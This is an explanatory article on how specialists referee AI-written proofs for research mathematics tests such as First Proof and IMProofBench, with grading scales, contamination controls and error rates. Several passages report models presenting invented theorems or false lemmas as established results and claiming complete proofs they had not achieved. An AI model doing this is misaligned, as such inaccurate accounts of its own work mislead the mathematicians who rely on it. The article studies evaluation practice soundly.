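# How experts grade AI answers to research-level mathematics questions, and the error rates they have found

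## What is graded, and why it takes an expert

For a long time, programs graded AI systems on mathematics tests by checking their answers against a list. During 2025 and 2026, mathematicians began to run a slower kind of test, in which they give AI systems questions from their own research and ask specialists to read the answers as closely as they would review a paper for a journal. A specialist who reads an answer this way and recommends a grade is called a referee.

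Most of the evidence comes from two projects. First Proof began in February 2026, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own unpublished work (*First Proof*, 2026). Two more batches followed, and referees graded the answers. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) is a private collection of problems, 77 in its current version, and each problem's author grades the proofs that AI systems write for it.

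In this field, a model means a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text that writes text in reply to a prompt. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times to draft, check and revise an answer. In the simplest design, one chatbot answers and another checks; *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes this for lay readers. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. A system runs one-shot if it gets the question once, with no human help and no second attempt, though a harness may call its models many times in that one run. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in First Proof's third batch, each of five systems, one of them open-weight, had one shot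 and 24 hours.

### Questions, proofs and lemmas

A research-level question is one that arose in a specialist's own research and that textbooks do not answer. In Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026), the reporter Joe Howlett contrasts such questions with homework, where the answer is a number the teacher can check. Research mathematicians try to prove that a statement is true or false. One of the ten questions in First Proof's first batch is, roughly, whether every network contains a fairly large group of points whose links to one another make up only a small part of the network, in a precise sense of "small". A random guess at the yes-or-no answer would be right half the time, so the questioner wants a proof.

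A proof is a sequence of statements ending in the one to be proved, where each statement follows from definitions, established results or earlier statements. Long proofs include intermediate statements called lemmas. In Howlett's simple example, one proves that 7 is bigger than 3 by first proving that 7 is bigger than 5 and then that 5 is bigger than 3. Lemmas in research can take months to prove. Most of the questions in the first batch were lemmas from larger works in progress. Abouzaid and colleagues chose them partly because each had a proof of about five pages or less.

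### Three kinds of answer

A judge may receive a final answer, a proof, or an account of what the literature says, and each needs a different check.

A final answer is a number, formula or other object that a program can compare with a key. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) shows how to turn theorems from research papers into questions with such answers. For example, one theorem gives the number of permutations of length n with certain symmetries, for even n, as n²/4 + 1. This becomes the question "how many are there?", with the formula as its key. Marking is then easy, but few theorems can be converted this way. The *RealMath* software extracted 14,747 theorems from 3,922 papers, and only 407 of them, under 3%, had a single exact answer. This requirement excludes inequalities. If a paper proves that some quantity is below 1/2, then "below 1" is also true, and comparing it with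 the key doesn't show how much credit it deserves. The requirement also excludes theorems that only assert that something exists, because all of their interest lies in the proof.

Answer keys can also be wrong. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems with final answers. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), Epoch announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, with a human review still to come.

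A proof has no answer key, even when the grader has a correct proof, because a different one may be just as good. For example, one question in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, meaning a family of objects that the coefficients count. Three systems gave three different interpretations, none of which matched the human solution, so the referees had to work through each one. They accepted all three subject to minor revisions.

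An account of the literature is a claim that a theorem exists in a particular paper and covers the case in question. A grader can check this by opening the paper. AI systems have become very good at finding such theorems. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave an AI system one of the many problems left by Paul Erdős and got back a reference to an existing solution. Sawhney and a colleague, Mark Sellke, then used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine more and partial solutions to another eleven.

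People sometimes mistake a summary of the literature for a proof. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the online database of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had found papers that Bloom did not know about. This was useful, but the model had not produced ten new proofs. The same confusion can arise in grading. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, one grader gave Gemini 3.0 Pro half marks on a research-level problem for finding the right reference and summarising it plausibly. The grader remarked that the answer should not count as a proof because it did not explain the core idea in detail.

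### Right number, wrong argument

Suppose someone is asked how many diagonals a pentagon has and answers: "A polygon has as many diagonals as corners. A pentagon has five corners, so it has five diagonals."

The answer of five diagonals is right, but the rule that a polygon has as many diagonals as corners is false. A square has four corners and two diagonals, and a hexagon has six corners and nine diagonals. The two counts agree only for a pentagon. A sound argument counts the ends of the diagonals. Each corner of a pentagon is joined by diagonals to two others (all except itself and its neighbours), which makes 5 × 2 = 10 ends, and every diagonal has two ends, so there are 5 diagonals. Both answers get full marks when graded against a key, but anyone who uses the false rule as a lemma and applies it to hexagons will get a wrong result.

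*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found a gap of around 16 percentage points between how often language models answered correctly and how often their written reasoning was correct. In the paper's own tests, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models.

For research-level questions, the closest comparison comes from IMProofBench, because many of its problems require both a derivation and final values that a program can check. One problem calls for a closed formula, in terms of a whole number g, for the number of graphs of a certain type, and then for the values at g = 3, 8 and 10,000. A program marks the values and a mathematician marks the derivation. One model submitted a formula that still contained a sum from 1 to g, and it lost one of the three points for the main question.

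On the 40 problems with both a final-answer part and a proof part, the correlation between the two scores was 0.51. Schmitt and colleagues therefore call final answers a useful proxy for proof grades, but it is a loose one, since a correlation of that size leaves about three quarters of the variation in proof grades unexplained. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.4, scored 75% on the final-answer parts of those 40 problems and gave complete proofs for an estimated 49% of a larger set of 62. Because the two sets differ, the gap between these figures is only a rough guide to how much final answers overstate a model's ability to write proofs.

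### Plausible and correct

An answer is plausible if a reader who does not check it would tend to believe it, and correct if every step in it holds. Fluent prose, the field's standard vocabulary and references to real papers all make a proof more plausible, but a single false step still makes it incorrect. For instance, the pentagon rule could be written as "By a standard double-counting argument, the diagonals of a convex polygon are in bijection with its vertices." This uses the correct mathematical vocabulary, but the claim is still false for every convex polygon except a pentagon.

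The referee reports from First Proof's second batch, in June 2026, show that clear writing and complete mathematics don't always occur together, even in answers from the same model. On a question about matroids (structures that generalise the notion of independence in algebra), the referees found ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer generally lucid and readable, but rejected it because it dwelt on easy material and covered the most crucial step with a vague paragraph about standard arguments. On a question about lattices, one referee called the same model's answer "not well written", but all three found the mathematics complete.

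For a metric geometry question contributed by Larry Guth, the model quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Guth and immediately deduced the desired result. The paper is real, but it does not contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement the model had been asked to prove. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for generating proofs, warns that a proof resting on an invented lemma can look logically sound.

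Most mistakes are less blatant. Going through logs and graders' comments, Schmitt and colleagues noticed that a flawed answer typically has just one simplifying assumption or incorrect claim. It makes the problem much easier, and the model states it confidently, perhaps as a "well-known result". They found no evidence that the models knew the arguments were flawed. Different models sometimes take the same shortcut independently, so a second model's agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

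People were already confusing correctness with helpfulness when the models were far weaker. Collins, Jiang and colleagues built a platform called CheckMate for *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023). Participants, who ranged from undergraduates to professors, worked through undergraduate-level proofs with an AI assistant and rated each reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and separately for helpfulness. The assistants were InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4, all since replaced.

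Across 261 interactions, the ratings for correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.83, but they sometimes differed. One GPT-4 reply got a 2 for correctness, meaning it had multiple critical errors, but a 4 for helpfulness because it gave the structure of a correct proof and named a theorem the proof could use. Some entirely correct replies got middling helpfulness ratings because they were long-winded.

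The most important finding for grading is that some participants who had said beforehand that they were not confident of solving a problem later rated a wrong reply as completely correct. Collins and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, since the participants were judging their own conversations. The ratings don't measure current models, but a reader who cannot solve the problem can still be misled in the same way, and AI answers are now much better written.

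### Why the checker must know the field

A gap is a step that a proof needs but does not justify, whether or not the step is true. No published proof includes every step, so a grader who penalised every omission would fail most human mathematics. The grader has to decide how much each gap matters, but a trivial gap and a fatal one can look identical, because both can appear as a statement with no derivation.

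Two answers from First Proof's second batch show why grading takes an expert. In one, about Möbius bands, a referee stopped at an unclear step, which on further analysis followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. In the other, on the matroid question, the answer from a harness called ProofCouncil relied on a "fact" credited to the literature that does not appear there. The referees thought it was probably true, but after a long search for a proof they had only some ideas, and they agreed that a proof would take substantial work. Someone outside the subject probably could not have told these two cases apart.

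Abouzaid and colleagues told the referees of that batch to decide doubtful cases by asking whether they would be so confident in a knowledgeable mathematician's ability to fix the error that they would not need to review the fix. The grading rules for olympiad problems in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) are similar. They treat missing details as minor if a competent reader can readily supply them, but a missing nontrivial argument as substantial "even if the final answer is correct". (The paper's rules for First Proof's questions are more lenient towards outlines.) To apply either test, a grader must know what counts as routine in the subject.

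The amount of detail is a poor guide to a proof's quality, at least in the answers from that batch. Human authors usually slow down where the argument gets hard, but the referees repeatedly found routine parts worked out meticulously and the most difficult steps glossed over. In *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that the answers had an unusual "texture", with abundant citations for the routine steps. A reader who does not know which steps are difficult will see what looks like a careful, well-referenced proof.

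Even a reader who finds the right place may miss the error. On a question about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a real kind of result but claimed that it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere, meaning outside a set of probability zero. ChatGPT had identified this as the key point in its answer. One referee explained the error, all three recommended rejection, and the editors noted that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

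All this takes time. Mohammed Abouzaid, another organiser, told Moskowitz that one of the main findings of the second batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions". A computer can check each step of a proof if someone writes it in Lean, a programming language made for the purpose, as happened with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) discusses. But First Proof's referees read answers written in ordinary mathematical prose.

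Even experts can miss errors they are not looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts examined AI answers to questions about scholarly papers. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination (material that a model makes up). When they were given a list of error types to look for, five found false citation details. Before that, one expert had happened to notice some because the mistake was in the expert's own name.

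## Choosing the questions and the judges

An error rate depends on the questions, the graders, and how the AI systems are run. Public announcements of AI results often leave these unclear. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list five weaknesses of such evidence, four of them from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. People announce successes but not failures. They often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost, or how much mathematicians helped. Parts of a solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody compares different models systematically on the same problems. Running a fixed list of questions under fixed rules addresses all of these weaknesses except the possibility that parts of a solution were already in the literature.

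### Questions with unpublished answers

AI researchers call a question contaminated if its answer may have been in a model's training data. To avoid contamination, First Proof uses only questions whose solutions have never been made public. For the second batch, contributors also agreed not to discuss the questions with AI systems outside a controlled trial. Nature described that batch as the first test in which mathematicians formally graded answers to research-level questions that were absent from the training data.

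Open questions are an alternative, but a problem listed as open may already have been solved in a forgotten paper, as happened with some of Erdős's problems. Graders also have no solution to guide them and, unlike with solved questions, can't be sure that a proof of reasonable length exists. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) avoids choosing questions for their difficulty by testing models on randomly sampled conjectures.

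A question can closely resemble published work even if its solution is unpublished. In 2025 Richard Schwartz published a proof that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. His question for the second batch asked for the same bound for bands built from triangles whose edges stretch or shrink, so no theorem in the paper applied directly. Before the test, Schwartz predicted in writing that a system would have to find its own proof, or else recognise that the paper was relevant and translate its arguments. Three of the four systems translated the paper's arguments. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum from reproducing a known solution to recombining known techniques, which can be legitimate research. First Proof's rule excludes known solutions but still allows systems to recombine known techniques, so success on a question partly measures how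 close the literature comes to answering it.

The protection ends when the organisers publish the solutions, which is why First Proof needs a new batch each time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes tests of another system on the second and third batches after their solutions were published. The testers switched off web access, which stops the system from looking up answers but cannot remove any solutions a newer model has learned in training. IMProofBench reuses its private questions and encourages authors to retire a question when new publications make it easier. Private questions last longer, but outsiders cannot check the grading as they can with First Proof's published referee reports.

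### Short proofs and advance statements

First Proof limited the human proof to 5 pages in its first batch, 8 in the second and 12 in the third. A limit keeps the grading feasible. Even with one, thirty referees met for two days in the second batch to read 39 answers of up to 12 pages each. The limit also restricts what the test can measure, because it excludes results that need a long paper.

Short proofs can be hard to find. One question in the second batch, from combinatorial topology, had taken the people who wrote it a few hours to solve. Another, about lattices, had taken Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy four to five months of serious effort.

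These figures come from statements that each question's author had to write before the test, describing what was new in the argument, how the proof went and how hard the problem was. Writing the statement beforehand stops an author from deciding, after a machine has succeeded, that the question was easy all along. The statements were poor predictors of what the systems could solve. All four systems solved the question that had taken a few hours, but two also solved the lattice question. None made substantial progress on a question from Larry Guth, who had spent about two weeks on it at a third of normal working time. The time a mathematician needs depends on what they already know. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński reported several days for their question, and a referee replied that an expert in certain recent papers could have done it in a few hours.

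In the second batch, one expert suggested by the question's author also refereed each human solution for clarity and correctness, and some authors revised their solutions as a result. This check was light by journal standards but useful, because a mistake in the reference solution could mislead every later grader.

### Trying the questions on AI models first

Before the second batch, the authors tried their candidate questions on several AI models: ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. They used a service with zero data retention, where the providers agree not to store what users send. Each attempt could last up to 30 minutes. The organisers wanted to know whether a model could understand the question, and whether a standard method or a closely related published proof would answer it.

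Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, gives a contributor's account of this stage. There were about 20 candidate questions, and their authors reworded them to get the best results from the models. One author found that the models could solve his problem once it was suitably phrased. Abouzaid and colleagues report that two questions were dropped, one because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and the other at its author's request after a model had found a reference from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the ten questions that made up the final test.

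Such trials remove questions that would have tested little more than a literature search, but they also bias the error rate upwards. Suppose a model can solve 8 of 20 candidate questions, so its error rate is 60%. If the organisers drop four of those eight because the model solved them in a trial, it fails 12 of the remaining 16, and its error rate rises to 75%. The effect in the second batch was probably smaller because only two questions were dropped. A system that failed four of the ten remaining questions had an error rate of 40%, which would have been 33% if the two dropped questions had been kept and it had solved both.

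The organisers' original request for problems that need a "nonstandard insight" may matter more, because it meant the batch was not a random sample of the questions mathematicians meet in their work.

The trials could also favour some systems over others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind Princeton's harness, Momus, had already failed every question in the final test. The questions had not been tried on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because it was not available with zero data retention. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was tested on its own and was also the main model in the other two harnesses, ProofCouncil and one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA).

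Schmitt and colleagues state that IMProofBench accepts questions regardless of whether a model can solve them. Question authors can test their drafts on GPT-5.5 up to 20 times a day, however, and an author who sees the model succeed may make the question harder, so some of the same bias can return.

### Who grades the answers

For each question in the second batch, First Proof recruited three specialists as referees from lists the question's author had suggested. Two or three of them read each answer, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was after asking the question authors for quick opinions. Referees could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own judgement. The editors then combined the recommendations into a single verdict. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that thirty experts also reviewed the third batch. The first batch had no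 formal grading.

In IMProofBench, each question's author grades the answers. The author knows the problem better than anyone and doesn't have to be recruited, which makes it easier to run a large collection over several years. But a lone grader's oversight can go unnoticed, and authors run out of time and may never grade newer models' answers to older questions. Schmitt and colleagues fill these gaps with a statistical model fitted to the grades they have. They had 39 graded answers from GPT-5.4, so its estimated rate of complete proofs on 62 questions depends partly on the statistical model's predictions.

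The contrast between the two projects is less clear than it sounds. One referee of the UCLA harness's answer to the Möbius question complained that the bibliography cited other papers and that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper was Schwartz's, so the question's author had evidently helped to grade the answer.

Referees who know the intended solution can go straight to the hard step, but they may also mark down an unfamiliar approach or read a missing idea into a vague passage. First Proof's referees knew the human solutions, since their reports compare the answers with them. In the second batch, all three referees rated ProofCouncil's answer to the heat-equation question essentially flawless, although it took a different approach from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result. IMProofBench's graders have also accepted proofs that were new to them.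 One remarked on being unfamiliar with the models' correct solution, "even though it is relatively fundamental". These cases are reassuring about how referees treat unfamiliar approaches, but they don't show whether referees read missing ideas into vague passages. Measuring that would require graders who had never seen the solution.

### Pay, donations and other interests

Contributors to the second batch had to confirm that they would do no paid work for AI companies from March to September 2026, well past June, when the results were published. Gilbert compares the worry about such work to the worry about drug companies sponsoring researchers or designing the trials of their own products.

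The contributors also debated whether they should be paid. Gilbert writes that mathematicians usually share problems freely, but that this data is "incredibly valuable". First Proof gave each referee modest research funding, and Moskowitz reports that its editors and directors received no compensation. IMProofBench attracts contributors with co-authorship and easy access to strong models.

First Proof asked for unrestricted donations from companies whose systems it was considering for the test, and had received money from OpenAI and Anthropic by June. Both companies then had systems in the third batch. According to First Proof's press release (2026), that batch also had support from Google.org, two other funds and DARPA, the US military's research agency. IMProofBench tests models from xAI and Google, and both companies let it use their models for free. Google also gave an unrestricted $30,000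 to ETH Zurich, where the project is based.

Unrestricted money gives a donor no formal say, but an organisation that hopes for another donation still has a reason to please the donor. First Proof's best protection is publishing the answers with the referee reports, so specialists can check any verdict they suspect is lenient.

Early access to the questions would do more direct damage than money, since a company could train a model on them. Schmitt and colleagues raise this concern about FrontierMath, to which OpenAI had privileged access. Testing a company's model over the internet also sends the questions to that company. This hardly matters for First Proof, which published everything within two weeks of starting the second-batch runs, but a leak would do lasting harm to a private collection that its owners reuse.

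The field is so small that some people work on both evaluating AI answers and producing them. Johannes Schmitt, Gergely Bérczi and others from IMProofBench built ProofCouncil, and Tao, whose lecture set out the weaknesses of uncontrolled evidence, was on the UCLA team. Neither team graded its own answers in First Proof.

### Hiding the names and controlling the runs

First Proof gave the systems' answers random animal names, such as Ocelot, Badger and Marmot, so the referees did not know which system had written which answer. The editors did know, so the last step, turning the referees' recommendations into a verdict, was not blind. The referees also knew that every answer came from a machine, and referred to "the AI system" in their reports. The test therefore cannot show whether they would have judged the same proof more kindly if a human had written it.

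Moskowitz reports that after the first batch it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had guided the AI's work. For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. Each harness started on a fresh rented computer, read the ten questions from a file and had 24 hours to produce ten typeset answers. It could call AI models and fetch papers from the internet, but its makers could not connect to it. First Proof then published the code, logs and answers.

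The organisers accepted only systems that used publicly available models, and turned down offers to test companies' unreleased ones. Others can therefore pay to repeat the test, but the results don't directly measure the companies' strongest internal models.

The rules allowed each system the same amount of time but set no limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness each ran for about 23 hours, while the logged times for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on nine questions total less than six hours. The instructions also differed. OpenAI supplied the prompt for ChatGPT, which told the model to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this literally will never report that it is stuck, so the prompt may have wasted some of the referees' time.

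First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five entrants: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's harness Siege, a new version of ProofCouncil, and two other harnesses, MerLean and Humanize. Humanize used Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, only Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean ran with web search on. This difference matters most when comparing how well the systems credited earlier work, because a system without search has to cite from memory.

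The scoring also changed between the second and third batches, and *From Solvers to Research* advises against pooling them into a single success rate.

### Two failed runs

ProofCouncil submitted no answer to Problem 6 of the second batch, the lattice question, because OpenAI's servers returned a series of errors and the harness ran out of time waiting for them. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that the answer would have been essentially flawless, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved this problem and ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other question. But ChatGPT's answer came from a separate retry.

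One answer is missing because of a server fault, and on a ten-question test, the choice of how to count it can change the error rate by ten percentage points. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* keeps it in the denominator, which gives ProofCouncil six passes out of ten. The October press release says that ProofCouncil solved nine problems in the third batch, two more than in the second. That implies seven in the second batch, so the release appears to count the missing answer as a success.

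The other failure affected Momus. Its makers reported that at least four calls to its model showed signs of a timeout or a race condition, in which parts of a program run in an unplanned order. The controlling software had also inserted disclaimers into some outputs. The referees graded the outputs as they were, and only one of the ten answers passed. It is fair to count these faults against Momus as a product, since anyone relying on such a system would have met them too. But the result is close to useless as a measure of how well Gemini 3.1 Pro can do mathematics inside a working harness.

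### IMProofBench's questions and runs

Schmitt and colleagues found contributors through workshops, flyers in mathematics common rooms and personal contacts. A contributor drafts a question on the project's website, and an administrator recruits a reviewer from the question's field. The reviewer checks the question's correctness and difficulty, and the administrator checks that it follows the project's guidelines. The question enters the collection only when neither has further objections.

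The 77 main questions range from hard oral-exam questions for a graduate course to 23 open problems. They have 129 follow-ups for automatic marking. The range is wider than First Proof's, so a model's error rates on the two tests are not directly comparable. The three outreach events acknowledged in the paper were all in algebraic geometry, which may have affected the mix of subjects.

The models had Python, a command line, the mathematics package SageMath and web search, except for GPT-5.2 Pro, which had only its built-in search. More tools did not always help. On the follow-up questions, GPT-5 scored 51.9% with no tools and 60.3% with web search, but 50.4% with search and a code interpreter together. Schmitt and colleagues suspect that it treated mathematics as programming whenever it could run code. The gain from search seems at odds with an impression Gilbert reports from First Proof's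 trials, that models were more often right without the web, though those trials concerned full proofs and newer models.

First Proof limits time, while IMProofBench allows 300,000 tokens for the main question and 100,000 for each follow-up. A bug counted the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's models, and some of those of Anthropic's models, twice, so some OpenAI runs stopped after only 150,000 to 185,000 tokens. This cut short 5 of the 39 graded answers from GPT-5.4, 11 of the 48 from GPT-5.2 and 1 of the 61 from GPT-5. Even if every one of those runs would otherwise have produced a complete proof, the bug lowered GPT-5.4's score on its graded answers by at most 13 percentage points. GPT-5.2's score could have dropped by as much as 23 points, which is enough to make its ranking against other companies' models doubtful.

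## What the grades mean

First Proof adapted the grades for its second batch from the recommendations that referees make to journals. Abouzaid and colleagues define four:

- Essentially flawless: any remaining disagreements are about style.
- Minor revisions: the answer has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- Major revisions: the answer carries out its strategy with a flaw that would take significant work to fix.
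- Reject: the strategy itself is not clearly salvageable.

The first two grades count as a pass. A journal author who gets major revisions can repair the paper and resubmit it, but a one-shot test gives an AI system no chance to revise, so major revisions count as a failure even when a specialist could fix the answer fairly quickly. One referee thought ProofCouncil's answer on von Neumann algebras (a kind of algebra of operators) took the correct approach, and estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it. The answer might have been useful to a mathematician stuck on that problem, but it failed because it got major revisions.

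When some referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay, the editors repeated the test described earlier: an error means minor revisions if a specialist could fix it without further review, and major revisions if not. The grade therefore depends on how predictable the repair is, which can differ from its length. An answer can pass despite missing a page of routine calculation, but fail because of one unproved sentence if nobody is sure how to prove it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same von Neumann question cited a paper for the main technical result without showing how to apply it. A referee agreed that the approach works, but wrote that this is "by no means obvious or routine", and the answer got major revisions.

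The editors also told the referees never to grade a comprehensible and mathematically correct answer below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. The referees agreed that the arguments in the UCLA harness's answer to the topology question were correct, but that the answer was not fit to publish. It used "admissible" throughout without defining it, and they had to guess that it meant a condition in the question. It still passed with minor revisions. ProofCouncil's answer on Möbius bands also passed with minor revisions, although it adapted parts of Richard Schwartz's paper line by line without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that a journal would probably have rejected a human submission like that immediately.

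An answer can get the top grade and still have flaws. ProofCouncil's answer on the heat equation got this grade, though it left some notation undefined and did not cite a key paper at the point where it used the paper's result.

The lowest grade, rejection, covers very different answers. On Larry Guth's question, ProofCouncil made some progress beyond the existing literature and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. ChatGPT claimed a full proof that rested on an invented theorem. Both answers were rejected, so the grades did not reward a system for acknowledging that it had not found a proof.

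### From recommendations to a verdict

The editors did not simply follow the majority of referees. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists each referee's recommendation beside the editors' verdict. The editors rejected ProofCouncil's matroid answer, although two of its three referees had recommended major revisions.

On the topology question, ChatGPT's and Momus's answers each received one recommendation of essentially flawless and two of minor revisions. The editors rated ChatGPT's answer essentially flawless but gave Momus's minor revisions, possibly because they thought most mathematicians would consider its notation incorrect. Both answers passed, so the difference affects only the count of flawless answers.

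The list may contain small mistakes. For two answers to the first question, it shows one referee choosing "essentially flawless", but according to the organisers' summaries, every referee asked for minor revisions.

### IMProofBench's progress score

First Proof's four grades describe how much work an answer still needs. IMProofBench's main score measures an answer's progress, with 0 for none, 1 for minor progress, 2 for major progress and 3 for a complete solution.

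Schmitt and colleagues also ask the grader to mark eight items true, false or "not sure". Four are errors: incorrect logic, hallucinated theorems or papers, faulty calculation, and conceptual error, meaning a fundamental misunderstanding of the mathematics. The other four are whether the answer showed understanding of the task, reached the correct result, offered an insight and was useful. Graders can also choose "not applicable" for the correct result, because the answer to an open problem may not be known.

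Graders have some freedom in using these categories. The website gives them a box for recording their own conventions, with the example "Matrix errors count as Calculation, Theory errors as Logic", so two graders may classify the same error differently. The meaning of "useful" also varies. The grading page describes a useful answer as one that would help someone learning the topic, but the paper's results section discusses answers that could help expert mathematicians.

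The marks can still provide information that the score doesn't. Graders found incorrect logic in 42% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, which gave complete solutions to an estimated 32% of questions. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions, but they suggest that at least a quarter of its answers were incomplete even though the grader noticed no logical error in them.

### Two answers about stable graphs

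The IMProofBench question whose answer is a closed formula in terms of g asks how many different stable graphs of genus g have exactly three edges. A stable graph is a connected set of points and edges, where an edge may loop back to its own point and several edges may join the same two points. Each point is labelled with a whole number, and a point labelled 0 must have at least three edge-ends. The genus g is the sum of the labels plus the number of independent loops.

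For g = 2 there are two such graphs. In one, three edges join the same two points. In the other, a single edge joins two points that each have a loop. All the labels in both are 0. For larger g, the author goes through the ten possible shapes with three edges and counts the ways to label each one, counting symmetrical labellings only once. The result is g³/9 + 7g²/8 plus a smaller part that depends on the remainder when g is divided by 6. This formula doesn't hold for g = 2, where it would give 3.

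Schmitt and colleagues describe how four models from 2025 did on this question. GPT-5 scored 3 out of 3. It calculated some values, worked out that the formula had to be a cubic whose coefficients repeat in a cycle of six, fitted the coefficients and identified the exception. Grok 4 scored 2 because its formula still contained a sum, which isn't allowed in a closed formula. It gave only a very brief sketch of the argument.

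Grok 4 lost its point because its answer was unfinished, and the paper reports no false statement in it. A First Proof referee might have passed the same answer with minor revisions, since a specialist could probably turn the sum into a closed formula without supervision. The thin sketch might still have counted against it. So a score of 2 on IMProofBench does not necessarily mean major revisions, and the share of complete solutions on IMProofBench may be a stricter measure than First Proof's pass rate.

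The other two models made minor progress at best. Claude Opus 4.1 overlooked some of the shapes with two points. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated the first three counts (2, 9 and 21) and claimed that the formula must be quadratic. But any three values fit some quadratic, so these counts were no evidence for the claim. The quadratic through them gives 38 at g = 5, where the correct count is 34. Gemini still earned credit on the follow-up questions for its value at g = 3.

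### Scores below zero

In the third batch, referees scored each answer separately for correctness, exposition (how clearly it is written) and attribution. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, the published correctness score is an average of the referees' scores on a scale from −1 to 1. An answer counts as correct if it averages at least 0.5, and a question with no submission scores 0.

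First Proof introduced negative scores to encourage systems to submit nothing rather than a wrong answer. Systems seldom hold back an answer unprompted. Schmitt and colleagues found that models almost always tried to give a definite answer, even to open problems, although users would much prefer no answer to a convincing but wrong proof.

Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. A system whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

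p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

The expected score is above zero only if p is greater than one half, so a system should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. More generally, if a wrong answer loses c points, answering raises the expected score when p is greater than c/(1 + c). A penalty of 2 raises the threshold to two thirds. With no penalty, any guess with some chance of being right is worth making.

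Suppose a system has a 90% chance of being right on each of six questions and a 20% chance on each of the other four. If it answers all ten, it will average 6.2 right answers and a total score of 2.4. If it withholds the four doubtful answers, it will average 5.4 right answers, but its average score will double to 4.8.

This is a problem for First Proof, because its press release led with the number of questions each system got right, and abstaining can never improve that number. Anthropic's Siege withheld five answers and got no credit for that in the headline count. A developer who cares mainly about the headline still has an incentive to let a system guess.

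The bar of one half is also based on the assumption that every answer earns either 1 or −1, but the published averages show that referees had at least one level in between. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.67 on one question, which two or three referees could not produce using only 1 and −1. Three referees could produce it with scores of 1, 1 and 0, or of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, but the averages alone don't show which levels were available.

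Intermediate levels make answering more worthwhile. If a half-right answer scores 0, for example, a system should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, even if its chance of being right is below one half. With a 30% chance of being right, a 20% chance of being wrong and a 50% chance of being half right, it gains an average of 0.1 by answering.

Averaging means that one referee can make an answer fail. If two referees award 1 and the third awards −1, the average is 0.33 and the answer fails. This makes sense for proofs, since a real error invalidates a proof no matter how many readers miss it. But the average is the same if the objector is wrong, so someone still has to read the reports.

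### Moving the threshold

To turn grades into an error rate, someone has to decide which grades count as correct. For First Proof's second batch, the verdicts on the 39 answers give these results:

| Grades counted as correct | Answers accepted | Error rate | Questions solved by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless only | 5 of 39 | 87% | 3 of 10 |
| Minor revisions or better | 17 of 39 | 56% | 7 of 10 |
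| Major revisions or better | 20 of 39 | 49% | 9 of 10 |

Ten of these answers came from Momus's faulty run. Without them, the error rate in the middle row falls to 45%.

Most of the difference comes from the 12 answers that got minor revisions. Abouzaid and colleagues use the middle row, which is suitable for judging whether a system has essentially solved a problem. Someone who planned to use the answers without consulting a specialist would want a stricter standard. The last row is hard to justify as a measure of correctness because the three answers it adds, by definition, need substantial repairs that someone should review.

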